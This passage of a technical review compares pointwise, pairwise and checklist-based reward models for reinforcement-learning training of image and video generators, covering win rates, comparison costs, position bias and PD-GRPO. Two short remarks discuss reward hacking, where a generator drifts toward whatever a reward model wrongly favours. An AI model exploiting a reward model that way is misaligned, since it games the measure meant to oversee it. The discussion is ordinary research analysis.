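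Both reward models used the same frozen vision network, DINOv3, to turn each vehicle image into a list of numbers. The pointwise model then converted each list into a score between 0 and 1. The pairwise model combined the two lists in both orders, producing the outputs $s_{12}$ and $s_{21}$, and calculated the chance that the first image was better:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\left(\frac{s_{12} - s_{21}}{2}\right)$$

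Swapping the images changes a probability of 0.8 to exactly 0.2, so this model can't have position bias. It ordered 95 percent of the test pairs correctly, compared with 91 percent for the pointwise model.

The pointwise model may have been at a disadvantage, though. Its scores can differ by at most 1, so under the Bradley-Terry formula it can't give an image more than a 73 percent chance of winning, a limit the pairwise model doesn't have. The test pairs also came from known degradation instead of human choices, so the result doesn't show which model agrees better with people.

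For training, the generator makes 16 videos of each scene, and the pairwise model compares the same vehicle in all 120 pairs. An image wins only if the model gives it more than an 85 percent chance of being better, so when two images are nearly identical, neither wins. Pref-GRPO's win rates don't filter out trivial differences in this way.

A wider spread of rewards may also matter more here than in GRPO. DiffusionNFT, the training method, uses each reward as a weight between 0 and 1, and the loss in the paper doesn't divide the rewards by their spread. If the rewards were all between 0.700 and 0.703, DiffusionNFT would treat the videos almost equally, while win rates would separate them.

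Zhang and colleagues trained the generator with each kind of reward on five unusual scenarios. They report that pointwise rewards helped only a little and sometimes caused visible artifacts, but the evidence is a set of example images.

They also needed another way to measure progress, because win rates within a group don't show whether the whole group has improved. They used the original generator as an anchor and compared its videos with those from the trained generator. The trained generator's chance of being judged better rose steadily above 50 percent. But the same reward model supplied both the training rewards and this measure, so the test could miss reward hacking. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) instead uses a set of reference images as an outside anchor, and treats a higher average score for generated images as a warning sign. It also keeps training the reward model to distinguish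 generated images from reference images.

### Twenty-eight comparisons for eight images

Later work, including *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026), has adopted Pref-GRPO's win rates. The main objection to them is the number of evaluations they require. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that scoring G images takes G evaluations, while comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2. Showing each pair in both orders, to check for position bias, doubles the number of comparisons.

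| Images in the group | Scores | Comparisons, one order | Comparisons, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 24 | 24 | 276 | 552 |

Wang and colleagues measured how long the reward model took at each training step. With eight images per prompt, it took 3 seconds for scores and 7 seconds for win rates. With 16 images, it took 5 and 22 seconds. The paper describes the increase from 5 to 22 seconds as 3.1 times, but it is 4.4 times. The time grew more slowly than the number of comparisons because the computers could run many at once. The extra 4 seconds for eight images may be acceptable, but the added time rises quickly with larger groups, which let a generator try more varied images.

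Those times seem to cover only one order per pair, since the number of comparisons in the paper matches the third column of the table. The order can matter, as Bai and colleagues found when they had three general vision-language models compare pairs of edited images in both orders. Qwen2.5-VL-72B changed its choice in 25.5 percent of pairs, Qwen3-VL-8B in 44.1 percent and Qwen3.5-9B in 54.7 percent, which is more than the 50 percent expected from random choices. But none of these models had been specially trained to compare images, and the formula in *ReinDriveGen* avoids the problem.

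Comparing each image with only a few others also saves time, but Bai and colleagues note that an image's reward then depends on which images it is compared with. A mediocre image could earn a high win rate if it is compared only with the two worst images in its group.

### Training on comparisons, rewarding with scores

Bai and colleagues train the reward model on comparisons, but use it to score each image separately when training a generator. A group of eight images therefore needs only eight evaluations.

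Their Thinking Reward Model, based on Qwen3.5-9B, first writes a checklist for the image. For the umbrella prompt, the checklist might include whether there are three umbrellas and whether the door is blue. The model marks each item as met or not, then gives the image a score from 0 to 10. The researchers first trained it on about 48,000 examples with checklists and scores, which a stronger model produced under expert supervision.

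They then trained it on about 4,000 preference pairs. The image generation pairs came from existing preference datasets. They made the image editing pairs from outputs in their own scored training data, so those comparisons were probably converted from ratings.

The first reward was based on the Bradley-Terry formula, but it pushed the scores of preferred images towards the top of the scale and those of rejected images towards the bottom. In the basic formula, raising a preferred image's lead from 3 points to 6 increases its predicted chance of winning from 95 to 99.8 percent, so widening the gap always improves the training objective slightly. As a result, the scores exaggerate small differences in quality.

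Their solution, PD-GRPO, stops increasing the reward once the gap between the two images' scores is large enough. The model evaluates each image eight times, without seeing the other. An evaluation of the preferred image earns a reward of 1 if its score exceeds the rejected image's average by more than a set margin, and 0 otherwise. An evaluation of the rejected image earns a reward if its score falls far enough below the preferred image's average. Suppose the rejected image averages 7.0 and the margin is 0.5. A score of 7.4 for the preferred image then earns nothing, while 7.6 and 9.9 both earn 1. The hinge loss in the caption-rating study similarly stops changing once the gap is large enough.

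The table shows how often different versions of Qwen3.5-9B preferred the same image as people did. Ties between scores count as half correct. The last row appears to come from direct comparisons by the original model.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | GenAI-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring, original model | 54.6% | 53.5% |
| Scoring, trained on checklists and scores | 67.7% | 62.8% |
| Scoring, also trained on pairs | 68.4% | 63.9% |
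| Comparing directly, original model | 66.1% | 64.5% |

The paper's main results leave out ties, which raises the trained model's accuracy to 71.2 and 67.9 percent. With ties included, training on checklists and scores produced about 90 percent or more of the improvement, and the preference pairs added only about one percentage point. The pairs helped more with image editing, raising accuracy on MMRB2's editing test from 53.0 to 58.2 percent.

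The last row supports using comparisons. Without extra training, Qwen3.5-9B seems to have been 11 points more accurate when comparing images than when scoring them, and about as accurate as the fully trained scorer. Training a good scorer may still be worth it, because the training happens once and saves work on every later group of images.

The scores also worked well for training generators. FLUX.1-dev improved from 0.66 to 0.73 on GenEval and from 70.84 to 77.60 on the short prompts of TIIF, a test of how well images follow instructions. Pref-GRPO raised the same generator's GenEval score by a similar amount, from 62.92 to 70.53 on a 100-point scale. But the two projects used different training settings, and Bai and colleagues didn't test their model against win rates, so the results don't show which reward is better.

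Another of their experiments suggests that more spread in the rewards doesn't necessarily produce a better generator. They trained an image-editing model, SenseNova-U1.5, with either their own reward model or a larger one, EditScore-72B. After 300 steps, the standard deviation of rewards within a group had fallen by 14.9 percent with their model and 50.5 percent with EditScore. Yet the two trained editors scored nearly the same, with 4.52 and 4.51 on one editing benchmark and 8.33 and 8.31 on another.

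Dividing by the standard deviation across many prompts instead of within one group also keeps GRPO from enlarging trivial gaps, and it takes less compute. Bai and colleagues did this in some of their training runs. If that standard deviation were 0.05, the scores of 0.700 to 0.703 would give advantages between −0.03 and 0.03 instead of −1.34 and 1.34. Wang and colleagues object that smaller advantages only slow reward hacking, because training still moves towards whatever the reward model wrongly scores higher. But win rates have the same weakness if the judge that compares the images makes the same error.

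*Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (2026) also trains a reward model on comparisons, using about 10,000 human preference pairs. During training, the model scores both images in a pair several times. Each score for the preferred image earns a reward equal to the share of the rejected image's scores that it beats. Once trained, the model scores one image at a time.

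### Scoring several answers in one pass

A reward model can also evaluate a whole group at once, without comparing every pair. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for text answers to questions about images and videos. Its model takes the question, the image or video and all the answers as one sequence, then gives each answer a score. Each score can depend on the answers that came earlier, which lets the model compare them, but the first answer is scored without reference to the others. The researchers shuffled the answers during training to reduce position bias.

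Two base models were more accurate on average over six benchmarks when trained to score answers together than when trained on the same data to score them separately. Scoring together raised Molmo2-4B's accuracy from 54.0 to 64.8 percent and Qwen3-VL-4B's from 63.0 to 65.1 percent. Qwen did better with separate scoring on three of the benchmarks, all of them tests with only two answers.

Scoring four answers together was up to 3.9 times as fast for videos and about twice as fast for images, mostly because the shared image or video is processed once. The saving should be smaller in image generation, where only the prompt is shared and every image is different. But comparing every pair among eight images means processing 56 images, while a single pass would process eight.

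Yang and colleagues also used both kinds of reward model to train Molmo2-4B with GRPO. Its win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 54.6 to 60.2 percent with the reward model that scores answers together, and to 55.8 percent with the one that scores them separately. The second reward model was much less accurate on the benchmarks, so better ordering of the answers could explain this result too. They tested accuracy with at most four answers at a time, half the size of Pref-GRPO's groups.
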